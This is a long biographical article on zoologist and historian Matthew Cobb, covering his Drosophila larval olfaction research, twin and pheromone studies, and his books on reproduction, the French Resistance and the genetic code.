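# Matthew Cobb: zoologist and historian of science

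## From psychology in Sheffield to a chair of zoology in Manchester

Matthew Cobb is a British zoologist and historian of science, and a professor emeritus at the University of Manchester. He studied how insects behave and detect odours, doing much of this research on the larvae (maggots) of *Drosophila*, the genus of small fruit flies that geneticists use as a standard laboratory animal. The wider public knows him mostly as an author. He has written popular histories of reproduction, genetics and brain science, two books on wartime France, and a biography of Francis Crick, who discovered the double helix of DNA with James Watson. He moved into zoology from psychology, and worked in France for eighteen years before settling in Manchester.

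Cobb's first degree was a BA in psychology from the University of Sheffield. He recalls in the autobiographical note on his University of Manchester profile that psychology there covered animal behaviour as much as human, and that Sheffield was one of the few places in Britain that worked on the behaviour genetics of *Drosophila*. Behaviour genetics is the study of how genes contribute to differences in what animals do. Researchers ask whether a change in a gene makes one animal act differently from another raised in the same conditions, rather than looking for a gene that contains a behaviour. In his second year Cobb read an article in *New Scientist* about a fly called *dunce*, the first mutant found to have a learning defect, and decided that this would be his subject.

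### The dunce mutant

He came across the article when the discovery that flies can learn was still new. Before 1970 there was no convincing evidence that any fly could learn to associate one thing with another, according to Byers's 1980 doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Studies on Learning and Cyclic AMP Phosphodiesterase of the dunce Mutant*. In 1974 Seymour Benzer and two colleagues trained *Drosophila* to avoid an odour by pairing it with an electric shock, which made it possible to investigate which genes learning depends on.

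One way to find out was selective breeding. A group in England under D. W. Fulker bred from the best and the worst learners for ten generations and produced a "bright" line that learned well and a "dull" line that did not learn at all. Genes clearly affected learning, but the two lines probably differed in many genes, and nobody could tell which ones were responsible. Benzer's group wanted a fly that differed from a normal one in a single gene, and Dudai, Jan and colleagues (1976) reported one in *dunce, a mutant of Drosophila deficient in learning*.

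Their test relied on fruit flies' tendency to run towards light. The researchers put about 40 flies in a tube and let them run towards a lamp into a second tube, where a copper grid carried an odour and a 90-volt current. After half a minute there, and a rest, the flies ran into another tube with a different odour and no current. They went through this sequence three times. For the test, the researchers used fresh grids with the same two odours and left the current off. Flies that had learned would avoid the odour previously paired with a shock. The learning index is the share of flies that avoided the shocked odour minus the share that avoided the other one, averaged over two runs in which the odours swapped roles. A score of 1 means perfect learning and 0 means none.

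Normal flies scored 0.31. To look for a mutant, the team treated males with a chemical that causes mutations, bred about 500 lines from them, each with its own possibly damaged X chromosome, and tested them all. About 20 lines failed. A fly that cannot smell or run properly will also fail, and only one of these lines had normal senses and movement yet still did not avoid the odour paired with a shock. It scored 0.04, and the researchers named it *dunce*, after the word that sixteenth-century humanists used to mock followers of the theologian John Duns Scotus.

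Much of the paper consists of checks that the defect lay in learning. In a separate apparatus the mutants avoided the odours as normal flies did. A minute of continuous shock slowed both strains equally, and both recovered in about ten minutes. When bitter quinine powder replaced the shock, normal flies learned (0.21) but *dunce* learned almost nothing (0.05). The result was less clear when the flies had to choose between the two odours under equal light. Normal flies scored 0.33 and *dunce* scored 0.13, so the mutants learned poorly but probably did learn something.

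Later work supports that more modest reading. Byers, who co-wrote the 1976 paper, found that the mutants lack an enzyme that breaks down cyclic AMP, a small molecule that carries signals inside cells, so cyclic AMP builds up in them. The excess disrupts how connections between nerve cells change with experience. *Characterizing choice behavior in Drosophila melanogaster olfactory classical conditioning*, a much more recent study, found that *dunce* flies remembered an odour paired with shock, but significantly less well than normal flies, and showed no significant memory of an odour paired with sugar. It is still true, as the mutant showed in the 1970s, that damage to one gene can impair learning in an animal that otherwise sees, smells, walks and courts much like any other.

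Cobb stayed at Sheffield for a doctorate in psychology and genetics. His thesis, dated 1983, was on courtship rather than learning, and compared seven closely related *Drosophila* species. The programme notes for BBC Radio 4's *Matthew Cobb on how we detect smells* (2020) call the flies' courtship behaviours "flirting rituals". Benzer used a chemical to create genetic differences, whereas comparing related species lets a researcher study how differences that have already evolved show up in behaviour. Sheffield continued to train people in the field after Cobb. The geneticist Kevin O'Dell's profile, *Kevin O'Dell*, lists a doctorate in behaviour genetics there from 1983 to 1986.

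### Twins in London

Cobb already had a job by the time he finished his thesis. From 1981 to 1984 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute of Psychiatry in London, where, in his own summary, he spent his time "getting twins drunk". He had moved from courting flies to drunk men, but he was again studying how far genes account for differences in behaviour. One of his co-authors was Fulker, who had bred the bright and dull flies. Cobb gives no reason in his account for choosing the job, so this connection may or may not have brought him there.

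Nobody can breed people for an experiment, and twins are the usual way round this. Identical twins share all their genes and non-identical twins on average half of those that vary, while both kinds grow up in the same household. If the members of non-identical pairs differ from each other more than the members of identical pairs do, genes are the likely cause. Cobb, Blizard and colleagues (1984), in *Preliminary Findings from a Study of the Effects of a Challenge Dose*, applied this to alcohol, with 12 identical and 7 non-identical pairs of men between 18 and 53. (Part of the money came from the Scotch Whisky Association.)

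The men arrived at 9.15 am with empty stomachs. About two hours later they had fifteen minutes to drink 0.8 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight (the paper prints milligrams, evidently a misprint), mixed with water and low-calorie orange squash. Over the next four hours the researchers repeatedly measured each man's blood alcohol, heart rate, swaying, alertness and desire for another drink, and also tested his memory and dexterity. As one would expect, alcohol impaired both. An hour after drinking, the men took an average of 402 seconds to complete a form board blindfold, up from 322 seconds sober, and their score for immediate recall fell from 56 to 42 per cent.

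Genes seemed to influence some of these changes. Non-identical twins differed from each other significantly more than identical twins in how their heart rate and body sway responded, and in how much worse they did on the form board and memory test. There was no such difference for blood alcohol or alertness, and only a weak one for craving, at a single time point. Instead, the men who drank more in an ordinary week craved more alcohol while intoxicated. Cobb and colleagues rightly called the results preliminary and asked for a bigger sample. With only seven non-identical pairs, one or two unusual pairs could shift the comparison considerably, and the team was comparing many measures at many times.

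Cobb found the work interesting, but it persuaded him that he "did not want to do research on human beings". He does not say why, though the study suggests one possible reason. A behaviour geneticist has little control over human subjects, and few of them turn up, whereas someone who studies flies can breed 500 lines of them.

### France, pheromones and smell

Cobb writes that British research was struggling under the Thatcher government and that it was easier to find work abroad. In 1984, during the miners' strike, he went to France on a Royal Society exchange scheme and joined Jean-Marc Jallon's laboratory at Gif-sur-Yvette, just south of Paris. The twin study, published that year, already listed Gif as his address.

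Jallon introduced Cobb to chemical communication, in which animals signal to each other by smell or taste. Many of the signals are pheromones, chemicals that one animal releases and that change the behaviour or physiology of another of its species. Cobb had spent his doctorate watching flies court, and he could now study a part of courtship that an observer cannot see. A male fly responds to the chemicals on a female's body as well as to her movements, so two species may behave differently because they produce different chemicals or because they react differently to the same ones. Genes can affect both the chemicals a fly produces and how it reacts to them. Jallon's student Jean-François Ferveur became Cobb's friend and collaborated with him for decades.

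When the exchange grant ran out, Cobb lectured for eighteen months in psychophysiology, the study of how mental and bodily processes relate, at the Université Paris-XIII in Villetaneuse. He joined the CNRS, France's national research organisation, in 1988 and stayed until 2002. The 1998 start date given in some biographical summaries cannot be right, because by then he had already worked for the CNRS at Orsay and moved to its ecology laboratory in Paris.

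During his CNRS years, Cobb began to study the sense of smell. His work on pheromones had concerned how chemical signals affect the animals that receive them. He now asked how animals detect and distinguish odours in general, including those that don't come from other animals. He chose the *Drosophila* larva for its simplicity, since by his figures it has 21 smell cells, compared with about 4 million in a human nose. From 1995 to 2002 he worked on chemical communication in ants. In Paris he also began to write about the history of science, encouraged by historians he met there, including Jean Gayon and Michel Morange.

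### Manchester

Cobb returned to Britain in 2002 to become a lecturer in animal behaviour at the University of Manchester, where he later became professor of zoology. The larvae remained his main research animal. He eventually returned to studying humans, working with Kara Hoover of the University of Alaska on how a gene for detecting odours varies among living people and what form it took in extinct humans.

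His teaching drew on most of his earlier work. He taught first-year students about evolution and, in a course called "A History of Biology in 20 Objects", about the science of the seventeenth and twentieth centuries. In the second year he taught invertebrate evolution. He ran the final-year course on chemical communication in animals and gave most of its lectures. In another final-year course, on the evolution of behaviour, his topics included predation, morality and consciousness. In 2007 he was his faculty's Teacher of the Year and also received the university's award for teaching excellence.

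Radio gave him a larger audience. He sometimes appeared as an expert on smell, as when he answered listeners' questions for twenty minutes on BBC Radio 5 Live (University of Manchester, *BBC Radio 5 Live Smell*, 2019). On *The Curious Cases of Rutherford & Fry*, he used flasks of pungent substances to show the presenters that genes affect how a person experiences some odours (University of Manchester, *BBC RADIO 4*, 2022). Other appearances were well outside his laboratory work, such as a discussion of the teenage brain with the physicist Brian Cox and the comedian Robin Ince (University of Manchester, *Professor Matthew Cobb guests on BBC’s The Infinite Monkey Cage*, 2018). Nicholson's *Scientist awarded medal for contribution to the history of biology* (2024) lists programmes he has presented on academic publishing, the origins of animals, the biologist Sydney Brenner and the gene-editing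 method CRISPR, as well as a 2021 BBC series on genetic engineering, *Genetic Dreams, Genetic Nightmares*.

Cobb's two main British honours both recognise this public side of his career. The first was the Genetics Society's JBS Haldane Lecture for 2021, named after the British geneticist, a gifted populariser. According to Arney in *A dominant character*, an episode of the society's podcast, the society gives it to someone with an outstanding ability to explain topical genetics to the public. In the Genetics Society's *JBS Haldane Lecture 2021* announcement, Cobb said that he would probably speak on the social history of genetic engineering, the subject of the book he was then writing. He did so at the Royal Institution in London. According to BioNews' *Dreams and nightmares of the genetic age*, he told the audience that humans had been altering genomes for thousands of years, first as predators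 and then as farmers.

In August 2024 the Royal Society (2024), Britain's national academy of science, awarded him its Wilkins-Bernal-Medawar Medal for "documenting the history of biology as both an author and broadcaster". The medal rewards excellence in the history, philosophy or social function of science, and comes with £2,000 and a public lecture. Earlier winners include the broadcaster Melvyn Bragg and the physicist Jim Al-Khalili. Cobb called the award a vindication of Manchester's support for work across disciplines, and Nicholson quotes him praising the School of Biological Sciences for encouraging its students to take courses in the history of science. The French government had already made him a knight of the Ordre des Palmes académiques for his books on the Resistance.

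He gave the medal lecture in June 2025, on Crick and on whether it matters who does science. Cobb argued that it usually matters little, according to the summary reproduced on the blog Why Evolution Is True (2025). If Watson or Crick had died in 1952, he argued, someone else would soon have found the double helix. He made an exception for Crick's later work, because he thought only Crick went on to draw out the deep implications of the structure. He also defended efforts to widen the range of people in research. BioNews' *The life and times of Francis Crick* reports that he criticised his hosts for keeping Elon Musk as a member.

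Cobb was close to retirement when he won the medal. Nicholson wrote in September 2024 that Cobb would soon become professor emeritus, and the science magazine Nautilus gives him that title on its author page, *Matthew Cobb*, which lists an article from December 2025. His biography of Crick had come out a month before that article.

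## Experiments on how a maggot smells

Cobb's work on larvae began with the question of how a nervous system tells one odour from another. Animals detect odours with olfactory sensory neurons, which respond to odour molecules and signal to the brain with spikes, brief all-or-nothing electrical pulses. Each kind of neuron usually responds to several odours, and each odour usually activates several kinds of neuron, so the brain has to identify an odour such as banana from the combination of neurons that respond. The neural code is the relation between a stimulus and the pattern of spikes it causes.

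Most animals have tens or thousands of smell neurons of each kind, so nobody can record them all. The larva has 21 on each side, each of a different kind, and can detect more than 60 odours with them, according to Cobb's University of Manchester profile. In principle, 21 sets of recordings would cover all the signals the larva's nose sends to its brain.

Before he had such recordings, Cobb had to infer the code from behaviour. One method was cross-adaptation, which tests whether larvae exposed to one odour then respond less to another. A cross-adaptation experiment with alcohols, published in 2000, suggested that activity in some nerve cells suppresses activity in others. *Olfactory coding in Drosophila larvae investigated* acknowledges that this suppression could have occurred in either the sense organ or the brain. Finding out what the neurons were doing required recording from them with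 an electrode.

### A larva with one working neuron

An electrode in the larva's nose picks up several neurons at once, so researchers need a way to tell their signals apart. Fishilevich, Domingos and colleagues, in Leslie Vosshall's laboratory at Rockefeller University, solved this problem by making larvae with a single working olfactory neuron on each side. They reported in *Chemotaxis behavior mediated by single larval olfactory neurons in Drosophila* (2005) that one neuron can be enough for a larva to track an odour.

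The method relies on ORCO, a protein that the larva's odour receptors need to work. Researchers start with flies in which both copies of the *Orco* gene are broken, so the larvae cannot smell. They then add two pieces of DNA by crossing. One makes the yeast protein Gal4 only in the neuron that normally makes a chosen receptor, such as Or42a. The other is a working copy of *Orco* that stays off unless Gal4 is present, so only that neuron regains ORCO. The other 20 neurons still fire spontaneously but do not respond to odours.

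Vosshall gave the flies to the Manchester group. *Modeling Peripheral Olfactory Coding in Drosophila Larvae* (Hoare, Humble and colleagues, 2011) describes how the group recorded from the larvae. They strapped each larva to a matchstick with stretchy film and pushed a fine glass electrode into the base of the dorsal organ, the larva's nose. Clean air blew over the head, and a valve diverted it through a flask of dilute odour for one second at a time. Each recording contained up to eight neurons, whose spikes differed in size and shape, and the neuron that changed its firing when the odour arrived had to be the working one. Because the electrode sampled neurons at random, it picked up the working neuron only about 30 per cent of the time.

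### Precise and fuzzy responses

Hoare, McCrohan and Cobb (2008), in *Precise and fuzzy coding by olfactory sensory neurons*, tested ten odours, all alcohols or esters. They recorded 296 neurons in control larvae, then used larvae with only one working olfactory neuron to see how identified neurons responded. Most neurons responded to a given odour in the same way every time, by firing either more or less. The researchers call this precise coding. In fuzzy coding, a neuron responds to only some of a series of identical puffs of an odour.

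The best evidence that faulty puffs did not cause the variability in responses comes from larvae with two working neurons, in which one neuron responded to every puff while the other responded to only some of them. Changing the odour's concentration or duration did not remove the variability.

The amount of fuzziness depends on what counts as a response. The team counted one only when a neuron's firing rate moved at least five spikes per second outside its range over the previous ten seconds, so a faint response could be missed. In the 2011 data, pairings of odour and neuron with weaker responses were not significantly less reliable, but the correlation was close to significance (r = 0.245, p = 0.066), so faintness may explain part of the fuzziness.

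Asahina and colleagues, in *A circuit supporting concentration-invariant odor perception in Drosophila*, used a different technique but saw consistent responses. They measured calcium with a fluorescent sensor where the neurons' fibres end in the brain. Hoare and colleagues suggest that the larva may already be cleaning up the signal at that point. They also note that calcium in the endings is an incomplete record of the spikes, and their experiments cannot show which explanation is right.

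### Guessing the odour from the spikes

The 2011 paper tested whether a group of neurons is reliable even if single neurons are not. It used a Bayesian decoder, a program that works out which odour would be most likely to produce a given set of spike counts. Suppose, for example, that there are only two neurons and two odours, and that in one second neuron A fires 10 spikes and neuron B fires 3. If earlier recordings show how often each odour produces those counts, the decoder picks the odour that produces them more often.

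| Odour (invented figures) | A fires 10 spikes | B fires 3 spikes | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 40% of puffs | 20% of puffs | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| Vinegar | 10% of puffs | 30% of puffs | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 |

If the two odours are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability of banana as 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.03), or about 73 per cent, so the decoder selects banana. Neuron B's response alone would have made vinegar more likely, but neuron A's response is stronger evidence. Multiplying the figures assumes that, for a given odour, the two neurons vary independently.

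The real experiment used 19 odours and lines of larvae covering 19 of the 21 neurons. Only 60 of the 361 pairings of neuron and odour produced a response, and most of those 60 were fuzzy. Eleven neurons responded to between one and three odours each, while one responded to 13. Three responded to nothing, which made them impossible to identify in a recording, and a fourth gave too little data, leaving 15 neurons for the decoder. The team also dropped one odour, octanal, because no neuron responded to it.

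On average the decoder named the correct odour 45.2 per cent of the time, from 12 per cent for pentanol to 77 per cent for 2-heptanone. Chance was 5.6 per cent, or one in 18, since 18 odours remained. As a further check, the researchers repeatedly scrambled which responses belonged to which odours and refitted the model. They put the limit for a significant result at 6.96 per cent, and every odour beat it. (The average itself is slightly uncertain, because the paper also gives 42.2 per cent for the full set of 15 neurons, in an analysis that removed them one at a time.)

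So the spike counts contain a good deal of information about the odour, even though many of the responses are fuzzy. The decoder used only the number of spikes in one second, and a larva has longer than that. But the team assembled each pattern from separate recordings, mostly of different animals, so the patterns don't capture any tendency of neurons in the same larva to vary together. Such shared variation could make the real code either easier or harder to read than the assembled patterns.

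The decoder was much worse at predicting what larvae do. The team put at least 20 normal larvae in the middle of a dish with an odour on one side, and recorded where they were five minutes later. How strongly an odour attracted or repelled them did not correlate with how well the decoder identified it. This isn't very surprising, since an animal may recognise an odour and not care about it.

A fairer test was whether larvae could find one odour while another filled the dish. The decoder separated three of the six pairs tested poorly. Larvae struggled with two of these, as expected, but had no difficulty with the third pair, heptanal and ethyl acetate. The decoder separated the other three pairs almost perfectly, yet in two of them each odour interfered with the larvae's response to the other, and in the third only one odour did.

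*Translation of sensory input into behavioral output via an olfactory system* (2008) had more success with the same kind of test. It measured the responses of all 21 larval receptors by placing them in adult fly neurons that lacked their own, and found that the more similar the responses to two odours were, the more one odour masked the other. The two neurons missing from the Manchester recordings may therefore matter, as may the four that the decoder left out. Six pairs are also too few to show much about odours in general.

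### The timing of spikes

Two odours can cause the same number of spikes with different timing. In *The peripheral olfactory code in Drosophila larvae contains temporal information*, Grillet, Campagner and colleagues (2016) looked for this in two kinds of neuron, Or24a and Or74a. For each kind, they gave 22 larvae five one-second puffs of each of four odours, and divided the spikes into 50-millisecond slices. A program averaged the responses to each odour to make a template, then matched a response that had not been used to make the templates to the nearest one.

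Guessing among the four odours would be right a quarter of the time. The program identified each of them with 80 to 87 per cent accuracy from a single Or74a neuron. Its accuracy from Or24a was 95 per cent for two odours but only 66 and 59 per cent for the others. The researchers then shuffled the time slices, which kept the number of spikes the same but destroyed their timing. Accuracy fell significantly in at least one phase of the response for seven of the eight pairings of neuron and odour. Or74a fired about 49 spikes per second for butanol and 50 for octanol, so the count alone did little to distinguish them.

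Nearly all such experiments are open to the objection that larvae live in their food and smell it continuously rather than in one-second puffs. The same paper addressed this with longer exposures. The neurons kept responding throughout 20 minutes of octanol. After three days of exposure, the Or74a neuron still fired about 60 spikes per second in response to octanol, though this was less than in unexposed larvae.

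### What the brain does with the signals

A program can find information in spikes even if the larva never uses that information. Grillet and colleagues therefore write that timing is part of the code only if it contains information that the spike count does not, and if differences in timing can change what the animal does even when the count is the same. Their experiment showed only that the timing contains this information.

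In a later study, *Behavior Responses to Chemical and Optogenetic Stimuli in Drosophila Larvae*, Clark, Odell and colleagues (2018) used light as well as odours to activate larval neurons, and found that different temporal patterns of activation led to different behaviour. This makes it more plausible that larvae use the timing of spikes, although a strict test would have to change that timing while keeping the number of spikes fixed.

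A neuron that adds little to identifying an odour may still help a larva reach it. The Manchester decoder lost little accuracy when the researchers removed five of its 15 neurons, which suggests a lot of redundancy. But *Complex and non-redundant signals from individual odor receptors that underlie chemotaxis behavior* found that individual receptors make distinct contributions when larvae track an odour. According to *Differential Contributions of Olfactory Receptor Neurons in a Drosophila Olfactory Circuit*, activating different neurons has different effects on how larvae run and turn.

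The Manchester recordings also used essentially one concentration of each odour, whereas a larva crawling towards food meets a rising concentration. Si et al. (2019), in *Structured Odorant Response Patterns across a Complete Olfactory Receptor Neuron Population*, filled the biggest gap in the 2011 data by testing all 21 neurons with many odours at varying concentrations.

### Flies, ants and extinct humans

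Cobb's other experimental work mostly concerned chemicals that animals detect on each other. In flies these are often cuticular hydrocarbons, waxy compounds on the surface of the body, some of which act as pheromones. In *Genetic elimination of known pheromones reveals the fundamental chemical bases of mating* (1999), Savarit, Cobb and colleagues used a gene to remove the known pheromones from female *Drosophila*. Males still courted these females, contrary to the models of the time, and the team concluded that mating depends on other, unidentified pheromones.

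Ten years later a Canadian group removed the cells that produce the hydrocarbons and found that males were even more attracted to the resulting flies than to normal ones. Cobb told Bagley, in *New role for pheromones?*, that this method was "much more precise and reproducible" than his own team's. He also pointed out that traces of hydrocarbon remained on the supposedly blank flies, so the unidentified pheromones might still be involved.

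In *Drosophila Cuticular Hydrocarbons Revisited* (2010), Everaerts, Farine and colleagues, including Cobb, reported 59 compounds on the flies, including 17 previously undescribed hydrocarbons. They rubbed a fibre over live flies to sample the same individuals before and after mating, and found that the mixture changed in both sexes. One well-known pheromone, *cis*-vaccenyl acetate, was undetectable on the surface of virgin flies and appeared only with mating, which counts against the idea that it influences courtship before mating.

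Cobb studied how such chemicals help determine which ants reproduce. *Diacamma ceylonense* has no queens, and a single mated worker, the gamergate, lays the eggs that become workers. In *Regulation of reproduction in a queenless ant* (2002), Cuvillier-Hot, Gadagkar and colleagues found that a future gamergate attacks infertile workers in the first days of her adult life. The attacks stop at about three weeks, when she begins to lay, and over the same period her hydrocarbons change from those of a sterile worker towards those of a gamergate.

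The researchers interpret this as a shift from force to chemical signalling. While she is unmated she can produce only sons, so the other workers would do better to lay male eggs of their own. Once she has daughters, the workers gain by raising them. The timing fits this interpretation but doesn't prove that the ants respond to the hydrocarbons. Baratte, Peeters and Cobb therefore tested synthetic versions and concluded that one hydrocarbon triggers a behavioural response. They didn't claim that it is the only fertility signal.

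The human work concerned OR7D4, a gene for a receptor that responds to androstenone, the compound that gives meat from uncastrated pigs an unpleasant taint. People perceive androstenone differently, partly because they have different versions of the gene. In *Global survey of variation in a human olfactory receptor gene*, Hoover, Gokcumen and colleagues (2015) examined 2,224 people from 43 populations and found patterns of variation that chance alone would not easily produce, which suggests natural selection.

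They also looked at the gene in a Neanderthal and a Denisovan, a member of an extinct human group known mainly from Siberia. The Denisovan version had two variants, one of them unknown in living people. The team made the Denisovan receptor in the laboratory, and its response to androstenone did not differ significantly from the modern receptor's.

In *Genetic and functional odorant receptor variation in the Homo lineage* (2023), de March, Matsunami and colleagues, again including Cobb and Hoover, extended the comparison to 30 receptor genes. Most variants in the extinct groups also occur in living people. Where they did not, the altered Denisovan receptors tended to respond more strongly to some odours than modern ones, and the Neanderthal receptors more weakly. The paper lists as a highlight that Neanderthals were less sensitive to odours than humans. That is a lot to conclude from three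 altered genes tested in cultured cells, which don't directly show what a Neanderthal would have smelled.

Cobb brought much of this subject together in *Smell: A Very Short Introduction* (Cobb, 2020), a 144-page paperback from Oxford University Press. He based it on the final-year course on chemical communication he had taught at Manchester since 2004. It has chapters on the genetics of smell, smell in animals and humans, and smell and memory. It also considers future treatments for smell disorders and what part smell might play in a world of robots.

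## Histories of reproduction, genetics and the French Resistance

Cobb's English translations include books by Gayon and Morange, the historians who had encouraged him in Paris. He translated Morange's *A History of Molecular Biology* (1998) and *The Black Box of Biology* (2020). He and Malcolm DeBevoise won the 2009 Translation Prize of the French-American Foundation and the Florence Gould Foundation for their translation of a third Morange book, *Life Explained*, according to Cobb's University of Manchester profile. His literary agency says he has translated five books in total.

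John Pickstone, a physiologist turned historian who became a friend and colleague in Manchester, broadened Cobb's view of how science develops. In a 2015 interview with Marchant, *The best books on The History of Science*, Cobb said he had thought it normal for a scientist to get money from the state, do the research, publish it and start the next project. He realised from Pickstone's *Ways of Knowing* (2000) that this describes perhaps three decades of the late twentieth century, and that commercial interests mattered much more before then. Pickstone also treats science as a kind of labour that, like other work, can develop from craft to industry. In molecular biology, a handful of people with crude techniques gave way to large research groups, and machines then took over much of the skilled work.

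### Writing without hindsight

Cobb told Marchant that historians get frustrated with scientists who write history mainly because scientists, especially in textbooks, describe the past as a straight line leading inevitably to the present. He thinks scientists should know better, since they make mistakes all the time in their own research. He compares the history of science to the growth of an embryo, which starts as a single cell that could develop into many different people, even though the adult looks like the only possible result. He also thinks historians' training makes them more critical than scientists generally are.

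When writing history, Cobb tries to forget what happened next and to describe a problem as people saw it at the time. He tells his students that they are not allowed to think people in the past were stupid. He also avoids words that his subjects didn't have. Seventeenth-century writers used "generation" for what we call reproduction and development. "Heredity" acquired its biological meaning only in the 1830s. Cobb believes that people without a word for something may be unable to think it, an idea he owes partly to becoming bilingual in France.

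He tells his stories in chronological order. He has considered going backwards or grouping chapters by theme, but each time decided that readers are better off knowing where a story starts and ends. He also looks up the weather to set the scene for, say, a meeting of the Royal Society in the 1670s.

Cobb is not a relativist, because he thinks science gives an increasingly accurate account of the world. He admires the historian Steven Shapin's *The Scientific Revolution*, which opens by denying that there was one, but he thinks there was, though it was long and untidy. He told an audience at Darwin College, Cambridge, that scientific revolutions, like the French Revolution, are much slower than they look afterwards. Since he believes that science makes real progress, he has to write about people who were wrong without thinking less of them for it.

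### Eggs and sperm

*The Egg and Sperm Race* (2006), published in the United States as *Generation*, began with Cobb's obsession with the Dutch microscopist Jan Swammerdam. No publisher wanted a biography, so Cobb wrote a book for general readers about where animals come from, a question Swammerdam had worked on.

In the early seventeenth century, people thought that insects arose from dust and decay and that human embryos formed from menstrual blood. They called ovaries "female testicles" and thought them as useless as male nipples, according to Huhtaniemi's (2007) review. Researchers in Italy and the Netherlands overturned much of this in the 1660s and 1670s. Francesco Redi's experiments provided evidence against spontaneous generation, Swammerdam and others argued that the ovaries produce eggs, and Antoni van Leeuwenhoek saw sperm through his microscope. Some people rejected spontaneous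 generation for religious reasons, because they believed life from nothing would contradict the order God had given the universe.

Swammerdam and Reinier de Graaf, who had been friends as medical students in Leiden, each accused the other of stealing the discovery of eggs. They asked the Royal Society to settle the matter, and it gave the credit to Nicolas Steno because he had published first.

Both eggs and sperm were known by 1680, but nobody established until the 1840s that each contributes equally to a new animal. This delay is the book's best illustration of Cobb's approach. Eggs and sperm look and behave so differently that people had little reason to see them as equivalent, and they had no concept of heredity to suggest what the two might have in common. *Conceiving conception*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes how this changed. The farmer Robert Bakewell bred sheep that reached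 full size in two years instead of four, which helped persuade people that something passes from parents to offspring. Once biologists understood that all living things consist of cells, they could see egg and sperm as equivalent cells.

Huhtaniemi, a reproductive scientist, thought the story well told until the last chapter, which rushes from the seventeenth century to modern genetics and mentions the discovery of fertilisation only in passing. The historian Jennifer Evans praised Cobb's scene-setting and his handling of the feuds, but found his attitude "somewhat progressivist". Cobb writes of the "ill-educated, superstitious masses", for example, and counts the belief that women could give birth to monsters as superstition. Evans points out that many people saw a monstrous birth as God's warning to a sinful community, a belief that made sense within their religion. Her criticism is fair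 by Cobb's own standard, because he applies his rule about the past more readily to Swammerdam and de Graaf than to the ordinary people around them.

### Occupied France

Cobb's two books on the Second World War also follow people who didn't know how things would turn out. *The Resistance* (2009) is about people who opposed the German occupation of France from 1940 to 1944. After the war, many people believed that heroic underground teams had worked throughout the country. Foot writes in *Collaboration's Twin* that academic historians had gradually undermined this belief over decades, and that resisters had at times been dismissed as a troublesome minority of no importance.

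Cobb's book on the French Resistance shows how few people resisted at first. Even later, the movement involved about 500,000 people, less than 2 per cent of the population, according to the figures in Maher, *Coherent account of danger and heroism*. Perhaps 100,000 of them died in combat or in the camps. They belonged to groups with different politics, which Jean Moulin, Charles de Gaulle's envoy, brought together in a national council before the Gestapo captured and tortured him in 1943. Publishers Weekly's *The Resistance* (2013) notes that Cobb used interviews, diaries, underground newspapers and archives, and that he considers de Gaulle's part overstated. Jonathan Fenby, recommending the book on Five Books, wrote that Cobb "doesn't shortchange the shortcomings of the Resistance" but leaves no doubt that it was a good thing. The book won the Anglo-French Society Award. Maher called it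 the first academic history of the Resistance in English, but H. R. Kedward had been publishing such work since the 1970s.

*Eleven Days in August* (2013) recounts the 1944 liberation of Paris almost hour by hour. Cobb argues that three parties were fighting over the future of France as well as against the Germans. The Allies saw no strategic value in Paris and meant to go around it. De Gaulle's Free French depended on the Allies but wanted to keep them from imposing a military government on France, and feared a communist uprising. The Resistance inside the city was impatient to start fighting and short of weapons.

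On 15 August the Allies landed in Provence, the Paris police went on strike, and the Germans sent more than 2,200 Resistance prisoners to concentration camps. A few days later, while the Resistance leaders were still debating when to begin an insurrection, they saw a French flag going up over the Ministry of Education. Cobb concludes that the uprising changed the situation the Allies faced, though Parisians did not free the city by themselves. He also thinks de Gaulle overestimated the threat from the communist fighters, because they accepted his leadership, could not have won alone, and lacked the support of most Parisians.

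Cobb also disputes a legend started by the German commander, Dietrich von Choltitz, who claimed after the war that he had saved Paris by disobeying Hitler's order to destroy it. Cobb points out that Choltitz lacked the means to destroy the city. Hitler had picked him because he obeyed orders, including orders to murder Jews in Crimea. The legend persists even in Jones (2013), *Eleven Days in August, by Matthew Cobb*, which describes Choltitz simply as the man who ignored Hitler's orders. Jones found Cobb a less stylish writer than the historian Richard Cobb (no relation), but called the book "the fullest account imaginable" of the battle.

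The historian Karine Varley (2014) judged the research meticulous and the approach academically rigorous. Her main objection concerned Marshal Pétain, head of the collaborationist Vichy government, whom Cobb places plainly on Germany's side. Varley agrees that Pétain was keen to collaborate, but says that some leading figures at Vichy remained hostile to Germany, and that readers need this background. She also notes that recent historians have turned from events in Paris to the colonial empire and the landings in the south. Several of them spoke at a conference that Cobb helped organise in London in 2014.

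### Genes as information

*Life's Greatest Secret* (2015) is a history of the genetic code, and the Royal Society shortlisted it for its Winton book prize. Each strand of DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit called bases, and a protein is a chain of about 20 kinds of amino acid. Biologists in the 1950s wanted to know how a sequence made from four kinds of unit could determine one made from about 20.

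The idea that genes contain information is recent, though people now take it for granted. Watson and Crick introduced the phrase "genetic information" in their second 1953 article in *Nature*. As Cobb (2017) explains in *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology*, other biologists quickly adopted the phrase, although nobody was clear what the information consisted of. In a lecture in London in September 1957, Crick said it was simply "the determination of a sequence of units". The order of the bases in a gene determines the order of the amino acids in a protein, and a biologist can describe that relation without knowing the chemistry behind it. Crick thought the order of the amino acids probably also determined the protein's three-dimensional shape, so the cell would need no separate instructions for folding it.

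He then asked where such information can go. Cells also use RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, as an intermediate in making proteins, so there are nine possible transfers among DNA, RNA and protein.

| Crick's view in the 1950s | Transfers of sequence information |
|---|---|
| Known to happen | DNA to DNA, DNA to RNA, RNA to RNA, RNA to protein |
| Possible, but without evidence | RNA to DNA, DNA to protein |
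| Impossible | protein to protein, protein to RNA, protein to DNA |

The last row is what Crick called the central dogma, which holds that once information has entered a protein, it cannot get out again. Many students instead learn that the dogma is "DNA makes RNA makes protein", a version that spread through Watson's 1965 textbook. The difference mattered in 1970, when two researchers found an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA and *Nature* announced that the dogma had been reversed. Crick replied, a little irritably, that he had never ruled this out. He had used "dogma" to mean a speculative assumption because he didn't properly know what the word meant.

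In the same lecture Crick predicted that small "adaptor" molecules would carry amino acids to the place where the cell assembles them. Two Americans were then finishing a paper reporting that they had isolated one. He also predicted that biologists would study evolution by comparing the sequences of proteins from different species. Cobb found no sign that the lecture changed the audience's minds at the time, and its citations peaked in 2014, with 52 that year. This fits his view that scientific revolutions look sudden only in hindsight.

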